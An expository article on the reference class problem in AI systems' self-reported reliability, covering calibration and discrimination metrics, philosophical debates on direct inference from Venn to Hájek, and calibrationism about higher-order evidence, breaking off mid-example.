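# The reference class problem when an AI estimates its own reliability

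## What an AI system claims when it reports how often it is right

The reference class problem is the difficulty of choosing which cases to count when estimating the probability of a single case. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the record of all drivers, of drivers the same age or of drivers in the same town, and each record gives a different figure. An AI system has the same problem when it estimates its own reliability. A chatbot can attach "I am 90% sure" to an answer, and a company can advertise that its assistant gets nine questions in ten right. Both statements are *reliability reports*, which are claims about how often a system is right, or how likely it is to be right, on some kind of question. The number depends on the set of questions counted, called the *reference class*. The question a user is asking now is the *target question*.

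Suppose the operator of an assistant has graded 1,000 of its past answers and found 900 right. A user then asks in Portuguese for the dose of a drug. The log of graded answers, the assistant's *track record*, supports five different reports.

| Past questions counted | Graded answers | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Medical questions | 100 | 80 | 80% |
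| Questions asking for a drug dose | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Questions in Portuguese | 50 | 47 | 94% |
| Drug-dose questions in Portuguese | 2 | 2 | 100% |

All five rates are true, and the target question belongs to all five classes. The 40 dose questions are among the 100 medical ones and account for the whole medical shortfall, because the assistant got 54 of the other 60 right, which is again 90%. The last row matches the target question best, but its two answers are hardly any evidence. An *overseer*, meaning a person or institution that decides how far to rely on the assistant, would probably let the answer through if the reported rate were 94% and send it to a pharmacist if the rate were 65%. Philosophers have long argued over whether any one such rate is *the* probability for the single case, but even a report that claims nothing about the single case leaves a good deal unstated.

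### The parts of a reliability report

In the claim "I am right M of N times on questions like this", "I" refers to a configuration, which is a language model (the kind of program behind most chatbots) together with its instructions, settings and often a scaffold. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools and steers it through a long task. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, a review by a research group that runs such tests, switching the scaffold alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A track record therefore belongs to one configuration, and a log that runs across an update may mix the records of two systems under one name. Published results seldom specify the configuration fully. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a survey of reported test scores, found that 96.5% of some 50,000 results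 lacked at least one detail needed for reproduction, most often the limit on answer length or the setting for randomness.

Whether an answer counts as right depends on how it is graded. A dose could count as right only if it matches the handbook's figure exactly, or if it falls anywhere in the safe range. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) graded the answers of five models on three sets of questions under two rules. Accuracy was about 11 points lower when the answer had to match the key exactly than when it only had to contain the key or form part of it. The key can also be wrong. Epoch AI gives an error rate of 43% for the easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

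Such decisions can change the reported success rate considerably, as a test with machine-checked proofs shows. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and then try to settle them. The raw count was 13 solved out of 100. The team then excluded eight problems that already had a solution when the model stated its confidence and five with faulty wording, including two that the model had "solved" because the problem statement omitted a condition. After these exclusions, the count was 9 solved out of 87.

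The reported rate also depends on how the N cases got into the log. An operator may have graded the answers that users complained about, or the ones that were easy to check. Even with a fixed test set, a success rate can mean two things, which *New Report*, a February 2026 publication from the US standards agency NIST, separates. *Benchmark accuracy* is the success rate on the questions in the test. *Generalized accuracy* is the rate over the wider population of similar questions, and its error margins are larger because another draw of questions would have given a different score. Two models can differ clearly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. An overseer with a new question wants the generalized figure.

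The words "like this" name the reference class. They are the only part of the sentence that connects the N old questions to the new one, and the part most easily left vague. A full report would be something like "Version 3 of this assistant, with its search tool on, matched the dosing handbook on 26 of 40 drug-dose questions that the clinic drew at random in the spring." This is better than "90%" because a reader can dispute each detail.

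### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to estimate how often a model is right is to calculate it from the model's track record, and this is the only method in which the reference class is explicit. But it requires graded answers, and a model usually has no record of these to consult during a conversation. The other methods take a number from the model itself, and we have to infer which reference class each number implies.

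A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the question and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 gets 0.684. Because this product shrinks as answers get longer, researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.88. Models learn these probabilities by predicting the next token in a huge body of text, so the implicit reference class is something like "passages in the training text that resemble this one". The probabilities therefore reflect wording as much as truth. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, pointed out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability between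 them although both are right, so they had their models choose from lettered options. The reference class also changes with the text before the answer. When Kim and Kang kept each answer the same and changed only the prompt, the average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732.

One can also ask the model how confident it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which shows the model its own answer and asks "How confident are you that the proposed answer is correct?", with a scale from 0 to 100. A variant called P(True) asks whether the answer is true or false and takes the probability of the token for "true" as the model's confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) found that for chatbots tuned on human feedback, the stated percentage was usually a better guide than the token probabilities.

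When an AI system states a percentage, nobody has specified its reference class, and the figure need not come from a count. The class can only be inferred from how the number varies, and sometimes it barely varies. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could pick out a teenager's writing, and DeepSeek V4 gave confidences averaging 88 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 5.2. A figure that steady works like the single rate for everything in the first row of the table, but it may not be the true rate.

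An operator can take the opposite approach by asking the model the same question several times and using the share of matching answers as the confidence. The reference class is then as narrow as it can be, the system's own attempts at this one question, but the share measures agreement, which is only a stand-in for being right. An assistant that gives the same wrong dose ten times out of ten gets a confidence of 100%. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and drew three extra answers to each. All three extra answers agreed with the original in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

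The last method trains a model to predict its own success. Kadavath and colleagues called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) describe a recent version in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They took multiple-choice questions with known answers and recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct option. They then trained a small set of added weights so that a number read from the model's internal state before it answered came close to that probability. This number is *in-advance* confidence, whereas P(True) is *after-the-fact* confidence, meaning the model's confidence in an answer already written. The reference class is the set of training questions, along with whatever the model has learned to treat as similar to them. On science and medical topics outside the training set, the predictions tracked how consistently the model answered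 more closely than how often it was right, so the trained number can unintentionally become more like the agreement measure.

### Calibration and discrimination

Whatever its origin, a stated confidence can be good or bad in more than one way. A system is *calibrated* over a set of questions if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are right:

P(right | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p that the system states.

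If the assistant gives 80% confidence to each of 100 answers and 80 of them are right, it is calibrated at 80%. Calibration has meaning only for a specified set of questions, so *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) defines a predictor as calibrated "under the distribution" from which the cases come. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the *expected calibration error*. They sort answers into bands by stated confidence, find the gap in each band between mean confidence and the share right, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. For example, suppose the assistant gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 54 are right, and 40 answers at 80%, of which 26 are right. The gaps are 0 and 15 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 6 points.

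*Overconfidence* is the amount by which the mean predicted success exceeds the actual success rate. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time, an overconfidence of 9 points.

*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and the one wrong answer has 0.7, the right answer has the higher confidence in two of the three comparisons, so AUROC is 0.67. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding 0.05 to all of them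 would not change it, but a calibrated system would no longer be calibrated.

The *Brier score* depends on both properties. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given at 0.9 scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score at the US Weather Bureau so that forecasters would gain nothing by stating a probability other than the one they believed. Brier added the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice the modern ones.

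Developers seldom publish any of this. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and found that none of them covered calibration.

### The base-rate reporter

The *base rate* of a reference class is the share of answers in it that are right. Suppose the assistant states 90% confidence for every question, which is its base rate over the 1,000 answers. Since 900 of them are right, it is perfectly calibrated over the log, and its calibration error and overconfidence are both zero. But every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so AUROC is exactly 0.5, and the stated confidence doesn't help find the 100 errors.

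The Brier score does register the difference, through a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Resolution measures how much the success rate varies across stated confidence levels, and uncertainty is q(1 − q) for a base rate q. For the base-rate reporter, the first two terms are zero and the score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, notes that the constant base-rate forecast is the only calibrated forecast with no discrimination. If the assistant instead states 65% on drug-dose questions and 91% (874 of 960) on everything else, it is still calibrated over the log, to within rounding, but its AUROC rises to about 0.56 and its Brier score falls to 0.087. The gain is small because dose questions are rare, but a user who asks about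 a dose is now told 65% instead of 90%.

A system can also be very badly calibrated and still rank problems usefully. In the conjecture experiment, the model gave itself an average chance of 0.617 on the 87 problems and solved 9 of them (0.103), but its AUROC was 0.714. Its Brier score was 0.351. Reporting "9 in 87" for every problem would have scored a better 0.093, but that would have required knowing the rate beforehand and would not have helped a mathematician decide where to start. Khaitan and colleagues observe that the model's ranking was useful for that decision.

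Calibration error on its own even favours uninformative reports. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who states each true probability gets a measured calibration error of at least one third, because almost every stated value is unique and so is compared with a single outcome, which is either 0 or 1, whereas the error of a forecaster who always says 0.5 shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. Wide confidence bands reduce the effect, but Hartline and colleagues prove that under every calibration measure then known, replacing a set of forecasts with their average never raises the error, and they built a new measure to remove that incentive. An overseer who rewards low calibration error and checks nothing else may therefore be rewarding uninformative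 reports like the one in the first row of the table.

If the system reports 90% confidence on every question, it would be expected to answer 36 of the 40 drug-dose questions correctly, but it answered 26. It would be expected to answer 864 of the other 960 correctly, and it answered 874. The shortfall of ten and the excess of ten cancel, so calibration over the whole log is perfect.

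## Why a single question has no single success rate

Suppose an overseer reads that an assistant got 65% of its drug-dose questions right, and so gives its next dose a 65% chance of being right. Philosophers call this pattern of reasoning the *statistical syllogism*, or *direct inference*:

1. A proportion r of the members of class R have property T.
2. This case is a member of R.
3. Therefore the probability that this case has T is r.

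Inferring a person's chances from a proportion resembles inferring that Socrates is mortal because all men are, but true proportions can give conflicting results for the same person, while true universal statements cannot. The English logician John Venn showed this in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, with the example of John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. If nobody with his cancer lives five years, it cannot also be true that every resident of India lives another twenty. But in Venn's invented figures, 98 in 100 men of thirty live another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. John Smith belongs to all three classes, so the same argument gives him a 98%, a 90% and a 20% chance of surviving the year.

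Venn said the problem arises because everything has an indefinite number of attributes, each of which puts it in another class. The problem is mild when the classes are nested, as thirty-year-old men are within men and men within animals. We then prefer the narrower class, so long as it has enough members to give a stable rate. The problem is worse when the classes only overlap. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. These rates don't settle whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should go, because both could be true whether nearly all English people with tuberculosis die there or nearly all recover. A doctor would probably go by the man's disease and not his birthplace. Venn agreed, but pointed out that this preference rests on medical knowledge found in neither rate.

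The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach later gave the difficulty its name, the problem of the reference class. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, state the overlapping version formally. Let F(e) be 1 if case e has the property in question and 0 if it does not. The problem arises for e when two classes S₁ and S₂ both contain e, neither lies inside the other, and

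Pr(F = 1 | S₁) ≠ Pr(F = 1 | S₂).

We can estimate the rate in each class by sampling from it. We cannot sample e, because it happens once.

### Alfred at the rodeo

Bolinger's *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* adapts a legal puzzle by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. A thousand people attend a rodeo and only 10 of them pay. Ten of the thousand are former Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three are Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he dodged the fee is 99% if we count him as a member of the crowd, 10% if we count him as a former Scout, and 33% if we count him as a Canadian. Nobody has a rate for Canadian former Scouts, because Alfred is the only one.

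Taken literally, these counts show that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make eleven people, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. If the number of payers is changed to eleven, the three rates barely change, and the counts fit equally well whether Alfred paid or gatecrashed. Tests of the rules that philosophers have proposed for choosing a class should therefore use the version with eleven payers.

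### Rules for choosing a class

*On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces a passage from Reichenbach about estimating the probability of death for a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis. We could use the death rate of forty-year-old men or that of people with tuberculosis. Reichenbach thought the choice was obvious: "We take the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics." If we have good figures for forty-year-old men with tuberculosis, we use those.

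Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* formalises the rule and describes its failures. The rule gives no answer for Alfred, because neither the Scouts nor the Canadians contain the other group and there are no statistics for the overlap. Reichenbach advised making no judgement in such cases, which avoids unjustified beliefs, but a court that must rule on Alfred's fee cannot follow that advice. The narrowest possible class is also useless, because it contains only the case itself and its rate is either 0 or 1. We can also build narrow classes to give any answer we like. In Thorn's example, we want to know the chance that a dachshund called Flint will reach the age of twelve. The class made up of Flint and every dachshund that died before twelve is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and almost none of its members reach twelve. We can do the same with an assistant's log. If we group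 the new dose question with the 14 dose questions that the assistant got wrong, the success rate of the class cannot exceed 1 in 15.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg noticed the problem of rigged classes in 1961. He and others allowed only classes defined by properties suitable for generalising, but Thorn complains that they didn't say which properties those are. Kyburg had a more exact remedy for classes that are too small. He stated every rate as an interval, and held that a narrower class does not override a broader one if its interval contains the broader one's. Suppose a quarter of Californians have degrees, and all we know about southern Californians is that the figure lies between 10% and 40%. That range includes 25%, so we may use 25% for a southern Californian. A class with one member gets the interval from 0% to 100%, so it overrides nothing. The assistant's two right answers out of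 two on Portuguese dose questions are hardly more informative, since at the usual 95% confidence level they fit any success rate from about 16% to 100%.

When overlapping classes conflict, Kyburg's approach can give a range. If one class has a rate of 0.4, another has a rate of 0.6, and we know no other relevant frequency, Thorn thinks it is reasonable to conclude that the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* also argues, against Reichenbach, that we can often draw an informative conclusion from two conflicting classes.

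But the rate for the overlap can lie outside the range, as Venn's example of travellers to Madeira showed. Alfred's range would run from 10% to 33%, yet the chance that he dodged the fee could be far lower. Suppose that being a Scout and being Canadian are independent signs of honesty, meaning that among payers, and likewise among gatecrashers, knowing whether someone is a Scout doesn't help predict whether they are Canadian. The odds of payment are 9 to 1 for Scouts, 2 to 1 for Canadians and 11 to 989 for the crowd. Bayes' rule combines them as 9 × 2 ÷ (11/989), which is about 1,618 to 1, so the chance that Alfred dodged the fee is about 0.06%. This calculation requires the rate for the whole crowd, which is the kind of further frequency that Thorn's condition excludes. An overseer usually has such an overall rate too, but seldom knows whether the signs are independent.

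Wesley Salmon, another American philosopher, wanted the broadest *homogeneous* class, one that no relevant division would split into parts with different rates. If Scouts pay at the same rate whatever their nationality, age or seat, then the Scouts' rate applies to every Scout and the conflict disappears. Venn had seen that his two Madeira tables could both be true only if at least one of the classes was a mixture. Homogeneous classes are hard to find, and Roth and Tolbert observe that finite data cannot verify a requirement covering every possible division. The requirement may also be too strict. If an assistant always gives the same answer to the same question, we can divide any class by question into parts that are all right or all wrong, so the only homogeneous rates are 0% and 100%.

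Others use causes to choose the reference class. Fetzer's *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'* faults statistical relevance for failing to separate facts that support a prediction from facts that explain an outcome. Fetzer replaces it with causal relevance and treats probability as a *propensity*, a tendency of the particular set-up to produce a result. *The propensity theory* (2007) rebuilds that view on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causality and argues that this solves the reference class problem. A causal test would exclude rigged classes such as Flint's, and it explains why Venn's doctor looks at the lungs. But it also discards useful evidence, such as a falling barometer, which helps predict rain without causing it. We also have to choose which factors to include in a causal model, so part of the original choice remains.

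The most practical proposal leaves the choice to statistics. In 2009 the legal scholar Edward Cheng suggested that courts treat rival reference classes as rival statistical models and compare them with a standard score such as the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of rates a model estimates, and L is the probability of the recorded data under the model's best-fitting rates. A lower score is better, and the first term penalises needless divisions. At the rodeo, a single rate for everybody scores about 123, separate rates for Canadians and everyone else score about 110, and separate rates for Scouts and everyone else score about 39. The test therefore favours classing Alfred as a Scout, which gives him a 10% chance of having dodged the fee.

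This is a real answer, and both sides in court could check the rule behind it. But the score measures how well a division predicts outcomes for the whole crowd of 1,000, not for Alfred in particular, and it compares only the divisions that somebody thought to propose. The result also depends on the amount of data. On the assistant's log of 1,000 answers, AIC rejects a division between Portuguese (94% success) and other languages (about 90%). With 10,000 answers at the same rates, it would accept the division. So the "right" class for a question in Portuguese would change because the operator had graded more answers, even though the assistant had not changed. Model selection finds a good estimate for a given amount of evidence, which is a more modest aim than finding the class to which the case really belongs.

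### Why Bayesians have the problem too

It is tempting to blame all this on *frequentism*, the view that a probability is a frequency in a class. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that changing the theory of probability does not help. His argument can be set out in four premises:

1. An adequate theory of probability has to explain why probabilities should guide belief and action.
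2. To do so it has to tie the probability of a case to something besides one person's opinion, such as frequencies, symmetries, evidence or physical tendencies.
3. Each of these ties depends on how we describe the case, and different true descriptions give different numbers.
4. A theory without any such tie avoids the problem, but it cannot explain why anyone should be guided by one number and not another.

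It follows that every theory able to guide belief has its own reference class problem.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Hájek defends one interpretation of probability at a time. The classical theory defines probability by counting equally possible cases, and the count depends on how we divide the possibilities. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, the chance that the next cube's side is under half a metre is 1/2 if we treat all lengths as equally likely and 1/8 if we treat all volumes as equally likely. The logical theory makes probability a relation between a statement and a body of evidence, so the probability varies with the evidence and the language used to express it. The propensity theory assigns probabilities to kinds of set-up, so we have to decide whether Alfred's set-up is "a rodeo" or "a rodeo attended by a Scout".

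Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, also called *credences*. If credences only have to obey the laws of probability, no reference class is needed, but then 10% and 99% are equally acceptable for Alfred. Most Bayesians also require credences to reflect known frequencies, so they have to decide which frequencies to use. A Bayesian could use everything we know about Alfred instead of picking a class, but that full description fits nobody else, so the number has to come from prior assumptions about how much Scouts and Canadians resemble him. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly concludes that relabelling probabilities for individual cases as credences does not solve the problem, because we still need to know which objective considerations should constrain the credences.

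Thorn objects that writers who call the problem decisive usually only describe it, and that Hájek's doubts about direct inference depend on peculiarities of Reichenbach's version. This is a fair objection to anyone who concludes that all classes are equally good. It is a weaker objection to the argument above, which shows only that the reason for preferring one class to another must come from outside the laws of probability.

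Hájek responded by treating *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given another, as the basic notion. Textbooks usually define it from unconditional probabilities, as P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Hájek instead holds that every probability is a probability given something. The figures for Alfred then don't conflict, because "99% given that he attended", "10% given that he is a Scout" and "33% given that he is Canadian" can all be true. Hájek says this solves the *metaphysical* problem of what Alfred's probability is, but concedes that it leaves the *epistemological* problem of which of the three numbers to act on.

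### Probabilities as predictions of models

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and denies that there is a problem. On this account, every probability is the output of a *prediction method*, which reduces the situation to an abstraction x, such as "woman with this gene mutation", and applies a rule that turns x into a number. Choosing a reference class is one way of choosing x. But x alone does not determine the probability, since two insurers can both describe a customer as a consumptive Englishman of fifty and consult different mortality tables. Höltgen uses this point against Hájek, whose conditional probabilities would have to be the same for both insurers.

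If we construct probabilities rather than discover them, we can judge them only by their usefulness. Höltgen's test is a form of calibration that requires the predictions for a set of cases to add up to the number of events that occur. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes you 1 unit of annoyance and getting wet without one causes 3. Carrying it is then best whenever the forecast chance of rain exceeds 25%. If the forecasts add up correctly both over the days when you carry it and over the days when you don't, your total annoyance will be exactly what you expected. Höltgen proves the general version, in which predictions need to be calibrated on sets of cases where the same thing is at stake. The reference class problem then becomes a choice of purpose. Different methods are calibrated on different sets, so you pick the one you expect to be calibrated on the sets you care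 about.

An institution that handles many cases can use either of two different rates, as Venn pointed out long ago. His insurance office could charge consumptive Englishmen either the English rate or the consumptive rate and break even over many customers, as long as the mix of customers stayed the same. Venn added that the mix would change once customers saw the tables, because every consumptive English person would sign up under the cheaper heading. An operator who may choose which success rate to advertise has a similar incentive to pick the more favorable one. But Venn concluded that "nothing whatever" followed about John Smith, the individual customer.

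Someone who must act on one answer is closer to John Smith than to the insurer. A nurse reading an AI's answer about a dose, in Portuguese, might have two success rates to choose from, 65% for dose questions and 94% for questions in Portuguese. Höltgen's theorem helps her more than Venn did, because it groups cases by what is at stake. A wrong dose can injure a patient, while the 50 Portuguese questions are mostly about other things, so the 94% averages over mistakes of very different severity. That is a reason to prefer the 65%, and it requires no claim about the question's true probability. The theorem doesn't help when the stakes are equal. If the rate were 65% for all dose questions and 80% for Portuguese dose questions, with fewer questions behind the 80%, she would again have to weigh the narrower class against the larger sample.

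A set of one prediction also cannot pass the test, because the outcome is either 0 or 1 and a prediction of 0.65 equals neither. Höltgen accepts that we can't expect calibration on a set as small as a few grave decisions, such as choices of cancer treatment. Good calibration in the past still gives some reason to expect a small error in the new case, but he suggests more caution than in low-stakes decisions that recur. He also recommends judging the policy behind a decision, not only the decision. On this view, the doctors who estimated Angelina Jolie's risk of breast cancer at 87% were entitled to call it her risk, provided everyone understood that another sound method could have given a different figure. The problem therefore partly remains for the nurse. Roth and Tolbert similarly argue that the arbitrariness shrinks when a model makes predictions about many people but remains for any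 one of them.

### Classes that only an AI system can supply

Venn's insurer could sort people only by what it could observe about them, and it got only one observation of each person's death. The operator of an AI system has more information for sorting questions and can observe more than one answer to each.

The operator can sort past questions by the state the system was in when it answered them. A stated confidence already does this by putting each answer in a class such as "answers this system gave at 90%". A number read from the system's internal state before it answers, like the one Yax and colleagues trained, does the same. Such a class can be more informative than any topic label, because the internal state may reflect something odd about a question that nobody thought to label. But it is still one class among others. If a calibrated assistant states 90% for a dose, the dose belongs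 both to the 90% answers, of which nine in ten are right, and to the dose questions, of which 65% are right, so it is in the same position as Alfred. Because there are so many internal numbers, it is also easy to produce a rigged class by accident. An operator who searches through thousands of them will find some that happen to pick out the errors in the log, and will need fresh graded questions to tell whether the pattern was luck.

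The operator can also run the system repeatedly on the same question. This seems to give Reichenbach the class he asked for, one as narrow as the question itself and as large as the operator wants. In a sense, the question then has its own success rate, but that rate applies only to the question as worded and the system as configured. Rephrasing the question or changing the randomness setting can change the rate, and with the randomness turned off it is 0% or 100%. More seriously, nobody can calculate the rate without knowing the right answer. If the assistant answers 5 mg in six runs and 50 mg in four, its success rate on the question is 60% if 5 mg is right, 40% if 50 mg is right, and zero if both are wrong.

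Reruns are more informative for questions that somebody has already graded. A 65% success rate on 40 dose questions could mean that the assistant has about a 65% chance of getting each one right, or that it always gets 26 of them right and the other 14 wrong. Running each question ten times would distinguish these possibilities, which a mortality table can't do for people, and so would partially test whether Salmon's condition holds. If the assistant always gets some questions right and the rest wrong, the 65% is only the chance that a new dose question belongs to the group it gets right. Rerunning the new question wouldn't show which group it is in if the assistant repeats its wrong answers as consistently as its right ones.

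## Whether a reasoner should trust its record over its reasoning

An overseer who reads a log can judge an assistant's new answer only by the record of some class of answers it belongs to. The assistant also has the reasoning behind the answer. Suppose it has calculated a dose of 5 mg and knows that 65% of its dose calculations are correct. If this calculation is sound, it supports 5 mg almost conclusively, but the record supports only 65% confidence in that dose.

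Epistemologists call the facts about the drug and the patient *first-order evidence*. The record is *higher-order evidence*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines as evidence about a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation. In the standard example, as Schoenfield (2015) tells it in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, a pilot bound for Hawaii works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel. The readings settle the matter, so a competent calculation would leave no doubt. Ground control then warns her of hypoxia, an oxygen shortage that impairs reasoning, and adds that people who do such calculations at her altitude get them right only half the time. If her calculation was in fact correct, how confident should she be that she has enough fuel?

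*Steadfast* philosophers think the pilot may stay confident, because her evidence does support the conclusion and a rule of good reasoning still applies when someone gets evidence of having broken it. But a steadfast reasoner can build a false record this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor with evidence that he is unreliable who marks his diagnoses correct whenever he feels confident in them. He soon has an excellent record and concludes that he was reliable all along. *Calibrationists* think the pilot's confidence should drop to 50%. Thomas Kelly's "total evidence" view allows a level of confidence in between, depending on the strength of each kind of evidence.

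### Matching confidence to reliability

White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether people should treat their own conclusions as they treat the readings of an instrument. If a thermometer is right half the time and you have nothing else to go on, you should be 50% confident in its reading. Under the matching rule for people, known as *guess calibration*, if someone concludes q from some evidence, their confidence in q should equal their prior expected reliability about q. "Expected" means an average weighted by probability, so someone who thinks there is one chance in four that their reliability is 50% and three in four that it is 90% has an expected reliability of 80%. "Prior" means that they estimate it without relying on the conclusion itself.

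Schoenfield makes that last condition a separate principle, *Independence*, because the rule achieves nothing without it. A pilot could agree that people in her position are right only half the time, but argue that her calculation shows there is enough fuel, so this must be one of the times she is right. Under Independence, she can't use the suspect calculation as evidence of its own reliability. David Christensen calls this *bracketing* one's reasons, and concedes that it is odd, because a pilot who brackets a correct calculation gives good evidence less weight than it deserves. He also points out that the warning applies to her in particular, so a colleague on the ground who did the same calculation from the same readings would have no reason to doubt it.

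Both parts of the view need a reference class. The pilot's judgement about her fuel is a single event, either right or wrong, so a reliability of 50% has to be the success rate of some group of judgements. Ground control chose calculations by people at her altitude. It could have sent a different figure if it had chosen calculations by pilots with her experience, or her own past calculations at that height. Independence then limits the classes she may use. She can't place herself among the pilots who calculated correctly, since only the suspect calculation puts her there. That class has the outcome built into it, as in the case of Flint the dachshund. She can use her altitude, her training or the length of the calculation, because she could know these without doing the calculation. Whether the calculation *felt* easy is harder to classify, because hypoxia could have produced the feeling.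 Schoenfield leaves open how much a reasoner must set aside. Adam Elga has suggested that on very large questions, such as whether one's moral beliefs as a whole are true, a reasoner would have to set aside too much to work out any reliability figure.

### Confidence in which answer?

Suppose ground control's figure is 60% and the pilot has miscalculated, concluding that she has enough fuel when her instruments show that she doesn't. Calibrationists have to decide whether she should be 60% confident that she has enough or 60% confident that she doesn't, and Schoenfield argues that both answers fail.

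Under guess calibration, the 60% goes to whatever she concluded. Schoenfield objects that this makes rationality too cheap:

1. If someone is highly confident in their own conclusion and follows guess calibration, their expected reliability must be high.
2. If their expected reliability is high, then under guess calibration high confidence in their conclusion is rational.
3. So anyone who is confident and follows the rule is rational, however badly they reasoned.

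A woman with an excellent record of simple reasoning about coins might see a coin land heads 100 times and conclude that the next flip will be tails. If reasoners should trust their records over their reasoning, her record would make her confidence in this fallacious conclusion rational.

One reply is to reject the first premise and hold that people who have never considered their reliability have no expected reliability. But then a person with a terrible record could stay rationally confident by never considering their reliability. Another reply is to limit the second premise to people with positive reason to think themselves reliable. The coin reasoner has such a reason, as most people do for most everyday reasoning. A defender could demand stronger evidence of reliability, but evidence of *un*reliability would have to meet the same standard, and the rule would no longer apply to many of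 the cases that motivated it.

A third reply treats matching as necessary for rationality but not sufficient. On the most plausible version, no level of confidence is rational for a person who has reasoned badly. Schoenfield imagines how the pilot might apply this. Lowering her confidence and turning back would be rational only if she had calculated correctly and so had enough fuel to go on, and she might well wonder why she should care about being rational.

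The coin example also depends on the choice of class. The woman has an excellent record on "simple reasoning about coins" but would have a poor one on "predicting tails after a very long run of heads." Using the second record would lower her confidence without anyone having to assess her logic. However, she is unlikely to keep such a record, and she would look for one only after noticing something odd about the inference.

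Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz describe two people, Anton and Ana, who reason from the same evidence. Anton correctly concludes q and Ana wrongly concludes the opposite. Both learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under guess calibration, each should be 60% confident in their own answer, and the two count as equally rational. Sliwa and Horowitz avoid this cheap rationality with *evidential calibration*, under which the 60% goes to the answer the evidence actually supports, so both should be 60% confident in q.

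But Ana can't follow this rule, because she has misjudged which answer the evidence supports. Schoenfield adds that the rule abandons the reason for adopting calibrationism. If a thermometer is 50% reliable, we put 50% confidence in its reading, not in the true temperature regardless of the reading. A broader rule in the same spirit can even correct the same mistake twice. Suppose a parent is 80% confident that their child will win a dance competition, then learns that such estimates have always been 20 points too high. The parent can infer that the evidence supports 60%, but the rule would then subtract another 20 points and give 40%, which is absurd.

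Schoenfield's tentative solution is to use guess calibration as a guide to the next step in one's thinking, and a separate theory to determine which beliefs the evidence supports. On this view, Ana is right to move to 60% confidence in her own answer, even though a better-placed observer could see that her evidence points the other way. An overseer who can't assess the reasoning has to use guess calibration anyway, because the assistant's answer is the only thing they can attach a success rate to.

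### The base-rate objection

Isaacs (2021), in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, argues that the view depends on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is when judging whether it is present. We can spell out a charge of this kind with an assistant that flags dangerous pairs of drugs:

1. Of 1,000 pairs, 10 are dangerous. The assistant classifies 90% of the dangerous pairs and 90% of the safe ones correctly, so its reliability about whether a pair is dangerous is 90%.
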